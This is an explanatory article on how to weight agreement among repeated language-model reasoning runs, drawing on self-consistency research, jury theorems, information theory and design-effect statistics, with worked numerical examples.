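# How AI systems should weight repeated reasoning paths that reach the same conclusion

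## What repeated reasoning paths are and how agreement is measured

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work through one question many times and produce a different line of reasoning each time. Developers often collect several attempts, compare the final answers, and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. If ten attempts at a question all end in the same answer, what probability should the system state that the answer is correct?

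Ten matching answers from one model justify less confidence than ten people reaching the same answer without conferring, but more than ten photocopies of one person's answer, though sometimes only slightly more. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 attempts per question by gpt-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Where at least 80% of the attempts agreed, the common answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The model is old and the prompts did not ask it to reason step by step, so the result is better evidence that agreement can mislead than of how often it typically does.

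### How a model produces a run

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and computes again from the longer text. The probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, is therefore a product over the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

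Here y_t is the token at step t and y_{<t} is everything the model has written before it. Picking tokens at random according to these probabilities is called sampling.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens. It raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A higher temperature gives the model no new information about the question. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran a forecasting model ten times per question at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, and describe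 it as stable but overconfident across these temperatures.

A model may write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Suppose the question is how far apart Henry's two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip if he stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. One chain of thought subtracts both end pieces, 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20, which also gives 25. A third leaves out the last 15 miles and gets 40. Each of these is a run, which is one sampled pass through the question, including its reasoning and final answer.

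Two runs on the same prompt differ because sampling is random and each token depends on the ones before it, so a small early difference can change the rest of the reasoning. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) should remove these differences, but on ordinary servers it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with load, and batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. Once the engineers made the arithmetic independent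 of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Because this kind of variation comes from rounding, it does not make one run an independent check on another.

### What can count as a repeat

A model can "reach the same conclusion again" in three quite different ways, depending on what one attempt can see of another.

Separate runs from the same prompt each start from the question alone, without access to the other runs' output. They share the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the wording of the prompt. Some systems rephrase the question between runs to test whether the answer depends on the wording.

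In a second pass within one context, the model answers a question and then works through it again, perhaps because a user asked it to check. Every new token now depends on text that includes the first answer. If the second pass reaches the same answer, the model may have derived it afresh or carried it over, and one cannot tell which from the final answer alone.

Reports from copies or other models are the conclusions a system collects after giving the same question to several instances of one model, or to models from different companies. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) lists multi-agent debate, repeated sampling and rephrased prompts as common ways to pool responses. In a debate, the instances usually also read each other's arguments, so five matching reports may come from five separate derivations, or from one derivation that the other four instances read and accepted.

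### Self-consistency

The best-known use of repetition relies on separate runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it as a replacement for greedy decoding and called it self-consistency. The procedure has three steps. Prompt the model to write a chain of thought, sample a number of runs, then discard the reasoning and return the answer that the most runs gave. In symbols, with m runs and final answers a_1 to a_m, the method returns

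$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator is 1 if run i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. The idea behind it is that a hard problem usually allows several routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to scatter. Wang and colleagues put this forward as a hypothesis, and their experiments bore it out for the models of the day. With 40 runs per question, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, then a leading Google model, on the grade-school arithmetic problems of the GSM8K benchmark rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

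With an older model, LaMDA-137B, self-consistency raised GSM8K accuracy from 17.1% to 27.7%. A vote over 40 greedy answers, each from a prompt with its worked examples in a different order, reached only 19.2%, so varying the reasoning helped far more than varying the prompt. The researchers also tried weighting each PaLM run by the probability the model had assigned to its text, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1%, no better than an unweighted vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

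Those gains date from 2022. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered the 77 questions of one official American law-school admission test five times and gave the same answer every time on 97.4% of them. Voting changed nothing because the model made the same few errors in every run.

In their 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues found that the fraction of runs agreeing with the winning answer on GSM8K correlated closely with accuracy, and they suggested using that fraction to estimate the model's uncertainty. Voting succeeds whenever the right answer is the most common one, by whatever margin, but a confidence estimate is useful only if the size of the margin indicates how likely the answer is to be correct.

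### Counting the answers

Suppose five runs return 18, 14, 18, 26 and 18. The majority answer is 18, and the agreement share, the fraction of runs that gave it, is 3/5 or 0.6. The majority answer only has to be the most common one, so if the runs had returned 18, 14, 18, 26 and 30, it would still be 18, with an agreement share of 0.4. A system also needs a rule for breaking ties, which occurred in 7.5% of cases on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and 0.8% of cases on GPQA, according to *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026).

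Measuring agreement requires a rule for which answers count as the same. "18" and "$18.00" should match, for example. The self-consistency baselines in *PoTRE* (2026) use exact string matching for short structured answers. For free-form financial reasoning, they use another language model to find the most common meaning, so that model's mistakes can affect the count. There also needs to be a rule for unusable responses. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, excluded responses that matched none of the options. Without this step, one model appeared to give 20 distinct answers on a four-option test.

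The same agreement share can also mean different things on different tests. In ten runs on a four-option question, at least three must pick the same option, so the share cannot fall below 0.3 even if the model is guessing. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, ten runs can produce ten different answers and a share of 0.1.

Small samples also inflate the agreement share slightly. If a model answers yes half the time and no half the time, the long-run share for either answer is 0.5. But in any ten runs one answer usually comes out ahead by luck, so the average agreement share is about 0.62. With 50 runs it falls to about 0.56. Nowak derives a general bound on this bias that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. More runs therefore give a better estimate of how often this model gives this answer to this prompt.

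### From agreement to odds

Converting such a count into a degree of belief requires odds and likelihood ratios. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 to 1, and 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by this ratio.

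Suppose the claim "the answer is 18" starts at even odds, and a run returns 18 with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so one run that returns 18 raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If a second run returns 18 and has the same ratio, the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. Ten such runs would raise the odds to 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. If the other nine runs instead duplicate the first, each has a ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

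Multiplying by the full ratio every time is valid only if the runs are independent given the truth, meaning that once the right answer is fixed, knowing one run's answer doesn't help predict another's. Such runs may still agree often because each tends toward the right answer, but they must have no other reason to agree. Runs of one model on one prompt do have other reasons, such as misreading the question in the same way. Extra votes can then add up to what *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls "a confident shared error".

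This condition is easily confused with the weaker one in Nowak's analysis, which assumes that the responses to a single prompt are independent draws from one distribution. That assumption fairly describes the sampler when the runs are separate. Rolls of a loaded die are independent in the same sense. A thousand rolls show precisely how the die is loaded, but no number of rolls can show whether the loading favours the truth.

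In Ding's figures, the likelihood ratios for high agreement are far below the textbook product of a million. On GPQA, gpt-4.1's majority answer across 50 runs was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when the agreement share was at least 0.8. The odds of being right therefore rose from 0.92 to 1.08, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini with chain-of-thought prompts, accuracy rose from 58% to 72%, a ratio of about 1.9.

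### Scoring a stated confidence

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, although its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers mostly use three scores, all of which can be computed for a system that answers ten questions, states a confidence of 0.9 on each, and gets six right.

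Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here there is one bin, so the ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If a system states 0.9 for every answer and 60% are right, each right answer scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.33. A system that always states 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of how many answers are right.

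AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. This system gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5.

If the system had stated 0.6 throughout, its ECE would drop to 0 and its Brier score to 0.24, but its AUROC would stay at 0.5. It would be calibrated, but its stated confidence would not help identify the four mistakes. AUROC does not measure calibration, so a system that states 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one still scores 1.

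Ding scored gpt-4.1's agreement share on GPQA as if it were a probability and got an ECE of 0.41 and a Brier score of 0.42, much worse than stating 0.5 every time. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment in which Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. Its AUROC was 0.88 for detecting errors that varied between runs, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that the model repeated in every run.

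Anyone building on a recent model will probably have to compute these scores themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

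## Deciding what a repeated conclusion is evidence of

Given a model's probability of producing each answer to a prompt, separate runs on that prompt are independent, like rolls of a loaded die. If the model answers "yes" to a yes/no question with probability 0.6, the majority answer is "yes" in about 75% of batches of 11 runs and about 98% of batches of 101. More runs therefore make it easier to identify the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

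In practice nobody knows those probabilities beforehand, so the runs are not independent even when the right answer is known. Suppose a tester knows that the right answer is "yes" and sees the first run return "no". That run may have been a fluke, but the model may also tend to get this question wrong, so the tester should now give "no" a higher probability on the second run.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

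The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another, an assumption that fails for repeated reasoning paths. In the theorem, a group votes on two alternatives, one of which is correct, and every voter has the same probability p, greater than 1/2, of choosing the correct one. The probability that the majority is correct then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and converges to 1, because the fraction of correct votes approaches p. If each voter is right 74% of the time, the majority is right 83% of the time in a group of three and 96% of the time in a group of eleven.

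Runs of one model can make correlated errors even though none of them sees another's output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the same problem among voters. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but their votes still correlate if they have heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat through the same heat and noise. Similarly, an error in one run raises the probability that something the runs share is misleading, and therefore the probability of errors in the other runs. Running a mediocre model more times therefore doesn't give the near-certainty it would if the runs were independent, like Condorcet's voters.

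### Jurors who share the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out what remains of the theorem when every juror in a trial sees the same evidence. In Condorcet's model the true state of the world, guilty or not guilty, acts on each vote directly. In theirs it acts on a body of evidence, and the evidence acts on the votes:

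$$X \to E \to (V_1, \dots, V_n)$$

Here X is the true state, E the evidence and V_i the vote of juror i. The votes are independent given E but not given X. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". You would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way.

Dietrich and List assume that each body of evidence has an ideal reading, the verdict that a perfectly competent observer would reach from it. This verdict can be false if the evidence is misleading, for instance if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene. They also assume that each juror matches the ideal reading with a probability above 1/2. As the jury grows, the majority becomes practically certain to match the ideal reading, so the probability that the majority is right converges to the probability that the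 evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors averages out mistakes in interpreting the evidence but does not correct for misleading evidence.

Wittgenstein makes a version of this point in section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he asks how a mental image of a timetable could confirm a memory if nothing can test the image. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* summarises his comparison as a person buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. The extra copies would expose a printing fault in one of them, but they cannot show that the reporter got the story wrong.

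### A worked example

The runs' shared basis is everything they have in common, including the prompt, any documents in it, and the model's weights. In a simple example, a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. The shared basis is sound with probability 0.8, in which case each run gives the right answer 90% of the time. It is unsound with probability 0.2, in which case each run gives the wrong answer 90% of the time. A single run is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

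If n runs all return the same answer, the odds that it is right are

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9^n + 0.2 \times 0.1^n}{0.2 \times 0.9^n + 0.8 \times 0.1^n}$$

The top line is the probability of n matching runs if their answer is right, and the bottom line is the same probability if it is wrong. As n grows, the terms containing 0.1^n approach zero and the odds approach 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The table compares the correct result with the result of treating the runs as independent given the truth.

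| Runs, all agreeing | Probability that the answer is right | Probability if one assumes independence | True likelihood ratio of the latest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.958 | 1.04 |
| 10 | just under 0.800 | over 0.9999 | 1.00 |

The second run adds some evidence, the third adds very little, and later runs add almost nothing, because the runs' errors are strongly dependent. A run is wrong with probability 0.26 when nothing is known about the others, 0.65 when one other run was wrong, and 0.90 when ten others were wrong.

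Dietrich and List draw a conclusion about criminal trials that also applies to automated systems. Suppose a court may convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 0.95. If the evidence in a case can support a probability of at most 0.80, then even a unanimous jury of ten million cannot justify a conviction. A system with the same threshold should never act on the question in the example, however many runs agree, but it would act after three if its developer had assumed the runs were independent.

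In this example, the share of runs that agree does not show whether their basis is sound. About 90% agree either way, on the right answer if the basis is sound and on the wrong one if it is not. Even 100% agreement would not distinguish the two cases, because Dietrich and List prove that both lead to the same limit in a large jury.

### When mistakes scatter

The ceiling in the example depends on the assumption that an unsound basis draws the runs to one wrong answer. Suppose instead that the question has ten possible answers and that an unsound basis leaves the model guessing, so each answer comes up 10% of the time. Everything else stays the same, except that the occasional errors under a sound basis are now spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. A single run is still right with probability 0.74. But when three runs match, their answer is right with probability 0.997, because a guessing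 model would rarely give the same answer three times.

Wang and colleagues had this situation in mind when they proposed self-consistency. Agreement is good evidence that the model is not guessing, but it is no evidence against a false belief or a misreading that leads every run to the same answer. In Ding's results for gpt-4.1, high agreement multiplied the odds of being right by only about 1.2, which looks much more like the two-answer example than the ten-answer one.

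### When the prompt settles the answer

Dietrich and List's ceiling comes from misleading evidence, and many questions people ask language models involve none. An arithmetic problem, for example, contains everything needed to solve it, so an ideal reader would never get it wrong. Under Dietrich and List's assumptions, a large enough jury would almost certainly get it right too.

One of those assumptions fails for language models. Dietrich and List require each juror to interpret the evidence as an ideal reader would more often than not, whatever that evidence is, but every real model usually gets some problems wrong. People do too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that mathematicians voting on a conjecture can err together even though logic alone determines the answer.

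The entry also presents a 2013 theorem by Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann that allows for this. It lets competence vary from case to case and fall below 1/2 in some, requiring only that competence exceed 1/2 by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The probability of a correct majority then still rises with group size, but it converges to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. For a model answering yes/no questions, this limit is the fraction of questions that it gets right in more than half of its runs, plus half the fraction on which it is evenly split. With more than two options, it is the fraction on which the right answer is the model's most probable one, apart from ties. More runs bring the majority vote's accuracy closer to that fraction, but raising the fraction requires a better model or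 a better prompt.

Condorcet's theorem requires runs that are independent and more likely to be right than wrong. If we hold the model and the full details of a question fixed, the runs are independent, but on some questions the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If we average over many questions instead, the model may be right more often than not, but its runs are no longer independent. The encyclopedia entry calls this a tension between independence and competence, and holds that realistic problems almost never satisfy both.

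### The limit on what repeated reports can add

The jury models rely on votes and majorities. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, makes a more general argument that covers reports of any kind, combined in any way. It uses mutual information, written I(Θ; Y), which measures how much learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about Θ on average, and which is zero if the two are unrelated. Let Θ be the fact in question, E some fixed evidence about it, and Y any collection of reports that depend on Θ only through E. The data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, then gives

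$$I(\Theta; Y) \le I(\Theta; E)$$

This is because someone who already has E could produce reports like Y themselves, by working from E and rolling dice wherever the process is random. Dice rolls carry no information about Θ, so they would learn nothing new about Θ from these reports. Bara concludes that however many reports a system generates, they add no information that was missing from their source. He calls a report that adds nothing to those already in hand an epistemic Sybil, after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant poses as many.

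The inequality limits the total information, but some repeats can still be useful. A first report may include only part of what a document contains, and a second reading may add more.

Bara points out that a model's weights also hold evidence, so for repeated runs of one model, E must include the weights as well as the prompt. For example, a model that paraphrases a report may correct it from what it learned in training, and the paraphrase then contains more information than the original. Even with the weights included, the limit can be too loose to be useful, because the prompt of an arithmetic problem, for instance, already determines the answer. Replacing E with the model's answer distribution for the prompt gives a tighter limit. The runs are random draws from that distribution, so no number of them can carry more information about the right answer than the distribution itself. In the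 two-answer example, knowing the whole distribution would mean knowing that the model favours one answer 90 to 10, which gives odds of exactly 4 to 1.

### Why the outputs do not reveal the problem

Bara shows with a small example that a system generally cannot detect the dependence by examining its own runs. A claim starts at even odds and is marked true in two reports, each right 70% of the time. The claim's probability is then 0.70 if the second report is a copy of the first, but 0.845 if the two are independent given the truth. The reports look the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only their content must give the same probability in both, and that probability will be off by at least 0.072 in at least one of them.

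Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a related result for AI agents that screen items for a human expert. They assume that the agents share an internal representation of each item, and that their outputs depend on the truth only through it. If the representation leaves any doubt about the truth, the error rate of every voting rule has a floor above zero that adding agents does not lower. An observer also cannot tell from the outputs how accurate the consensus is, because the agents would produce the same pattern of outputs whether their shared representation tracked the truth or inverted it.

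In Chang and Zhang's illustration, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts would accept 120 of those. The nominations are equally compatible with the experts accepting all 200 or none. Some statistical methods estimate each agent's error rate from patterns of agreement, without using correct answers. These methods measure errors relative to whatever the agents have in common, and they assume that this is the truth, which cannot be tested from the outputs. In the two-answer example, the agreement between runs would also look the same if the chance of a sound basis were 0.2 instead of 0.8, but the favoured answer would usually be wrong.

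### An experiment with up to 32 reports

Bara also tested how large the errors become when a system ignores the dependence. He had a small model from Anthropic's Haiku line work out companies' total quarterly revenue from short memos, and he invented the companies so that the model could not know the answers from training. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The companies' true revenues averaged 500, but the figure behind each memo deviated from the true one with a standard deviation of 50.

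A simple statistical procedure then combined the model's reports on each company into an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time, treating all reports as independent. With one report per company, the intervals contained the true revenue for 94.0% of the 300 companies. With 32 reports on the same memo, they did so for only 26.3%, because the extra reports made the intervals much narrower but barely improved the estimates.

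To check that the number of reports was not itself the problem, Bara held it at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. Coverage (the fraction of intervals containing the truth) was 40.0% when all 16 reports came from one memo and 92.7% when each came from a separate memo. The latter was the same as for a procedure that tracked which memo each report came from.

That second procedure still fell short when all the reports came from one memo. It allowed for the memo's own error but assumed that the model's misreadings of the memo were independent, and its coverage fell to 85% in the worst case. Bara estimates that about 72% of the variance in reading errors was common to all readings of a memo, so repetition could average out only the remaining 28%. Averaging 32 reports instead of using one reduced the typical error only from about 96 to about 87, where independent misreadings should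 have brought it to about 52. Once the procedure took the correlation into account, coverage stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to try this correction after seeing the simpler version fail, but he estimated the correlation on a separate set of 100 companies, which makes the good fit more convincing.

He also tried to infer the number of sources from the reports' wording, by grouping reports with similar written rationales. Replacing the rationales with differently worded ones, while keeping the estimates the same, changed the average number of apparent sources by 1.4. Increasing the actual number of memos from one to four changed it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. This shows that reasoning paths can look different without resting on different evidence, but it does not show how often the method would fail in ordinary use, because the rewording was deliberately artificial.

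These results come from one small model and one type of synthetic memo, and a stronger model would probably make fewer of the arithmetic mistakes that Bara observed. The 72% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to other systems. But reports from a single memo reach a ceiling whatever the model, because the ceiling follows from the mathematics.

### What a limited reasoner learns from recalculating

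People make mistakes when they add, so someone who adds up a long bill twice and gets the same total has more reason to trust it. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from the second addition, because the numbers on the bill determine the total.

In the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) on scepticism with regard to reason, David Hume argues that the rules of arithmetic are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so someone who works out a long sum can only regard the result as probable. A mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time he goes over it, more when his friends approve of it, and most when the learned world accepts it. Hume adds that merchants do not rely on their accountant's skill alone, but also structure their accounts to give further security against mistakes.

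Hume is right that repetition can justify more confidence, and Bara's inequality is compatible with this. The inequality concerns how much information the source contains, but a limited reasoner has so far extracted only some of it, possibly with errors. Recalculating can recover what the reasoner missed and correct the errors, but it cannot add information the source lacks. Hume's ordering also fits the shared-basis account, although he does not put it in those terms. A mathematician rereading his own proof still has every misconception he had the first time, while his friends share only some of them and the learned world as a whole shares fewer still.

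Epistemologists have recently asked whether double-checking makes sense for someone who already has the answer. Jane Friedman argues in *Inquiry and Belief* (2019) that one should not inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. Elise Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?* (2022), defends checking even what one already knows, because a check can make a person more certain or the belief more resilient. The dispute matters less for a system that reports probabilities, since a probability of 0.74 or 0.99 leaves the question somewhat open. For such a system, a check is worth running only if it could give a different answer when the first one is wrong.

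### Slips and shared errors

Whether another run could give a different answer depends on the kind of mistake. A slip is a mistake that the model makes on only some runs. In the bike-trip problem, one run left out the last 15 miles and answered 40, while the others answered 25. A shared error is one that many runs make for the same reason. If the person who typed the problem had mistakenly written 20 miles instead of 30, every careful run would answer 25 and be wrong.

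The two-answer example contains both kinds, and one can separate them. When the basis favours an answer, a run that returns the other one has slipped. Let q be the probability that the answer on which all the runs agree is the one that the basis favours. This is 0.9 after one run, 0.988 after two and 0.999 after three, so repetition very quickly rules out a slip. The probability that the basis is sound remains 0.8 throughout. The probability that the answer is right combines the two:

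$$P(\text{right}) = 0.8\,q + 0.2\,(1-q)$$

The second term covers cases where a slip happens to cancel an unsound basis. As q approaches 1, only the 0.8 remains. The whole gain from 0.74 to 0.80 comes from eliminating slips.

Whether repetition reveals a mistake also depends on how often the model makes it. If the model makes a mistake on 10% of runs and is otherwise right, a second run will expose it nine times out of ten, and a larger vote will nearly always overrule it. If the model makes the same mistake on 60% of runs, ten runs will almost certainly disagree with each other, which is a useful warning, but the majority will tend to support the mistake. If the model gives the same wrong answer on every sampled run, the mistake is called a self-consistent error, and repetition cannot detect it.

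This affects how a system should respond to later information. In the two-answer example, the probability that the answer is right is 0.74 after one run, and a second run that gives the other answer brings it back to 0.5. After ten matching runs, one run that gives the other answer leaves the probability at 0.80, because that run is almost certainly a slip. If the system learns instead that its basis was unsound, say because the prompt misquoted a document, the probability falls to 0.1 if it had done one run and to almost zero if it had done ten, because ten matching runs leave practically no chance that a lucky slip produced the right answer.

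## Measuring how far the runs depend on each other

In the two-answer example, a developer who assumed the runs were independent would be far too confident after only three matching runs. The developer can avoid this mistake by measuring how strongly the runs depend on each other. This requires labelled questions, which are questions whose answers the developer already knows.

The measurement compares how much the fraction of "yes" runs varies across questions whose correct answer is "yes" with how much it would vary by chance. If runs were independent given the truth, the fraction would vary only by chance. When runs share errors, nearly all of them get some questions right and nearly all get others wrong, so the fraction varies much more.

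### The procedure

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) makes this comparison in five steps for repeated yes/no judgments by language models.

1. Draw N runs on each labelled question, using the model, prompt and temperature that the finished system will use.
2. Separate the questions whose right answer is "yes" from those whose right answer is "no".
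3. For each question, compute the fraction of runs that answered "yes". Then find the mean p and the variance of these fractions within each group.
4. Divide each group's variance by p(1 − p)/N, which is the variance that independent runs would produce. Statisticians call this ratio the design effect.
5. Average the two design effects, weighting each by its number of questions, and convert the result to a correlation:

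$$\rho = \frac{\text{design effect} - 1}{N - 1}$$

The result, ρ, is the intraclass correlation, which here means the correlation between two runs on the same question. It is 0 if the runs are independent given the truth and 1 if every run on a question gives the same answer.

In the two-answer example, where the runs' shared basis is sound for 80% of questions, 74% of runs on the "yes" questions return "yes". If the runs were independent, the fraction returning "yes" in ten runs per question would have a variance of 0.74 × 0.26/10 = 0.0192. The actual variance is 0.1114, because the fractions cluster around 0.9 when the basis is sound and around 0.1 when it is not. The design effect is therefore 5.79, and ρ is 4.79/9 = 0.53.

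Skipping step 2 can make an accurate model's runs look highly correlated. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on every question, its errors are independent, and half the right answers are "yes". The true ρ is 0. If the developer puts all the questions in one group, the fractions of "yes" answers cluster around 0.95 and 0.05, and the formula gives 0.81 only because the model mostly answers "yes" to one half of the questions and "no" to the other. Zhang and Martinez found that two of their models appeared much more correlated than the others until they separated the questions. In one comparison in *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of the people that language models name in their answers, pooling two groups of prompts raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35.

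*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) seems to make this mistake. It reports that five models' votes on each software package were worth about 1.6 independent votes, but it calculates the expected variance from a single overall rate of positive votes. The models presumably agreed in part because they correctly recognised the same packages, so 1.6 is probably too low.

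For questions with many possible answers, the developer can score each run as right or wrong and keep all the questions in one group. This measures whether runs fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer.

### The effective number of runs

A correlation is easier to interpret as a number of runs. Score each run 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose that these scores have variance σ² and that any two runs on the same question have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of N runs is then

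$$\frac{1}{N^2}\left[N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

In the left-hand bracket, the first term adds up the variances of the N runs and the second adds up the covariances of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. The average of M independent runs would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two variances equal and solving for M gives the effective number of runs:

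$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

As N grows, the equivalent number of independent runs approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, eight runs count as 8/3.1 = 2.6 independent runs, and no number of runs counts as more than about 3.3.

The average in this derivation is the model's accuracy over questions of this type. In the two-answer example, ten runs on one question give as much information about that accuracy as 1.73 runs on separate questions would. Anyone measuring a model's accuracy should therefore add more questions before adding runs to each one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 runs in which the variance between questions is about five times the variance within them. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each.

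The formula comes from survey research. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish, who defined the design effect in 1965 as the variance under the actual sampling design divided by the variance under simple random sampling. Interviewing ten people on one street is cheaper than interviewing ten across a country, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the interviews provide less information about the country. Repeated runs on one question are like interviews with residents of one street.

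Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for sources, such as experts, whose errors are correlated. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper bounds on the set's precision as "remarkably low".

### Ten judgments worth fewer than two

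Zhang and Martinez, who work at Google, collected 52,500 judgments from seven models whose weights anyone can download. Each model saw a reasoning question, a proposed answer and usually a reference answer, and judged whether the proposed answer was correct. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, at temperature 0.7. The researchers then compared the judgments with human labels.

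On the balanced part of the test, where about half the proposed answers were correct, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93 across all 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten judgments were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The table shows results for four of the seven models under the standard prompt, with accuracy calculated from the published error rates.

| Model | Accuracy | ρ | Effective number of ten runs | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
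|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 55% | 0.885 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78% | 0.503 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 0.717 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 95% | 0.878 | 1.12 | 1.14 |

Zhang and Martinez found no apparent relation between correlation and model size, model family, or whether the model reasoned by default. The correlations were almost identical for Gemma-3-1B, which was barely more accurate than a coin toss, and Gemma-4-26B, which was nearly always right.

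For the most correlated model under the standard prompt, doubling the number of judgments from ten to twenty would hardly help, raising the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. The 1.123 is an extrapolation, because the researchers collected only ten judgments per item and assumed that later ones would be correlated in the same way. When the harder, unbalanced part of the test was included, the ceiling on the effective number ranged from 1.04 to 3.13.

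### From judging to open-ended reasoning

The experiment shows that a model's judgments can be very strongly correlated even when they are sampled at an ordinary temperature. It is weaker evidence about a model that has to produce its own answer, and Zhang and Martinez don't claim that their figures apply to other tasks.

One reason is that a judgment has only two possible values, so two wrong judgments on the same item always match, whereas wrong answers to an open question can differ. Zhang and Martinez also turned off extended reasoning in every model that allowed it. A long chain of thought gives a run more chances to make a mistake that other runs avoid, which would probably lower the correlation.

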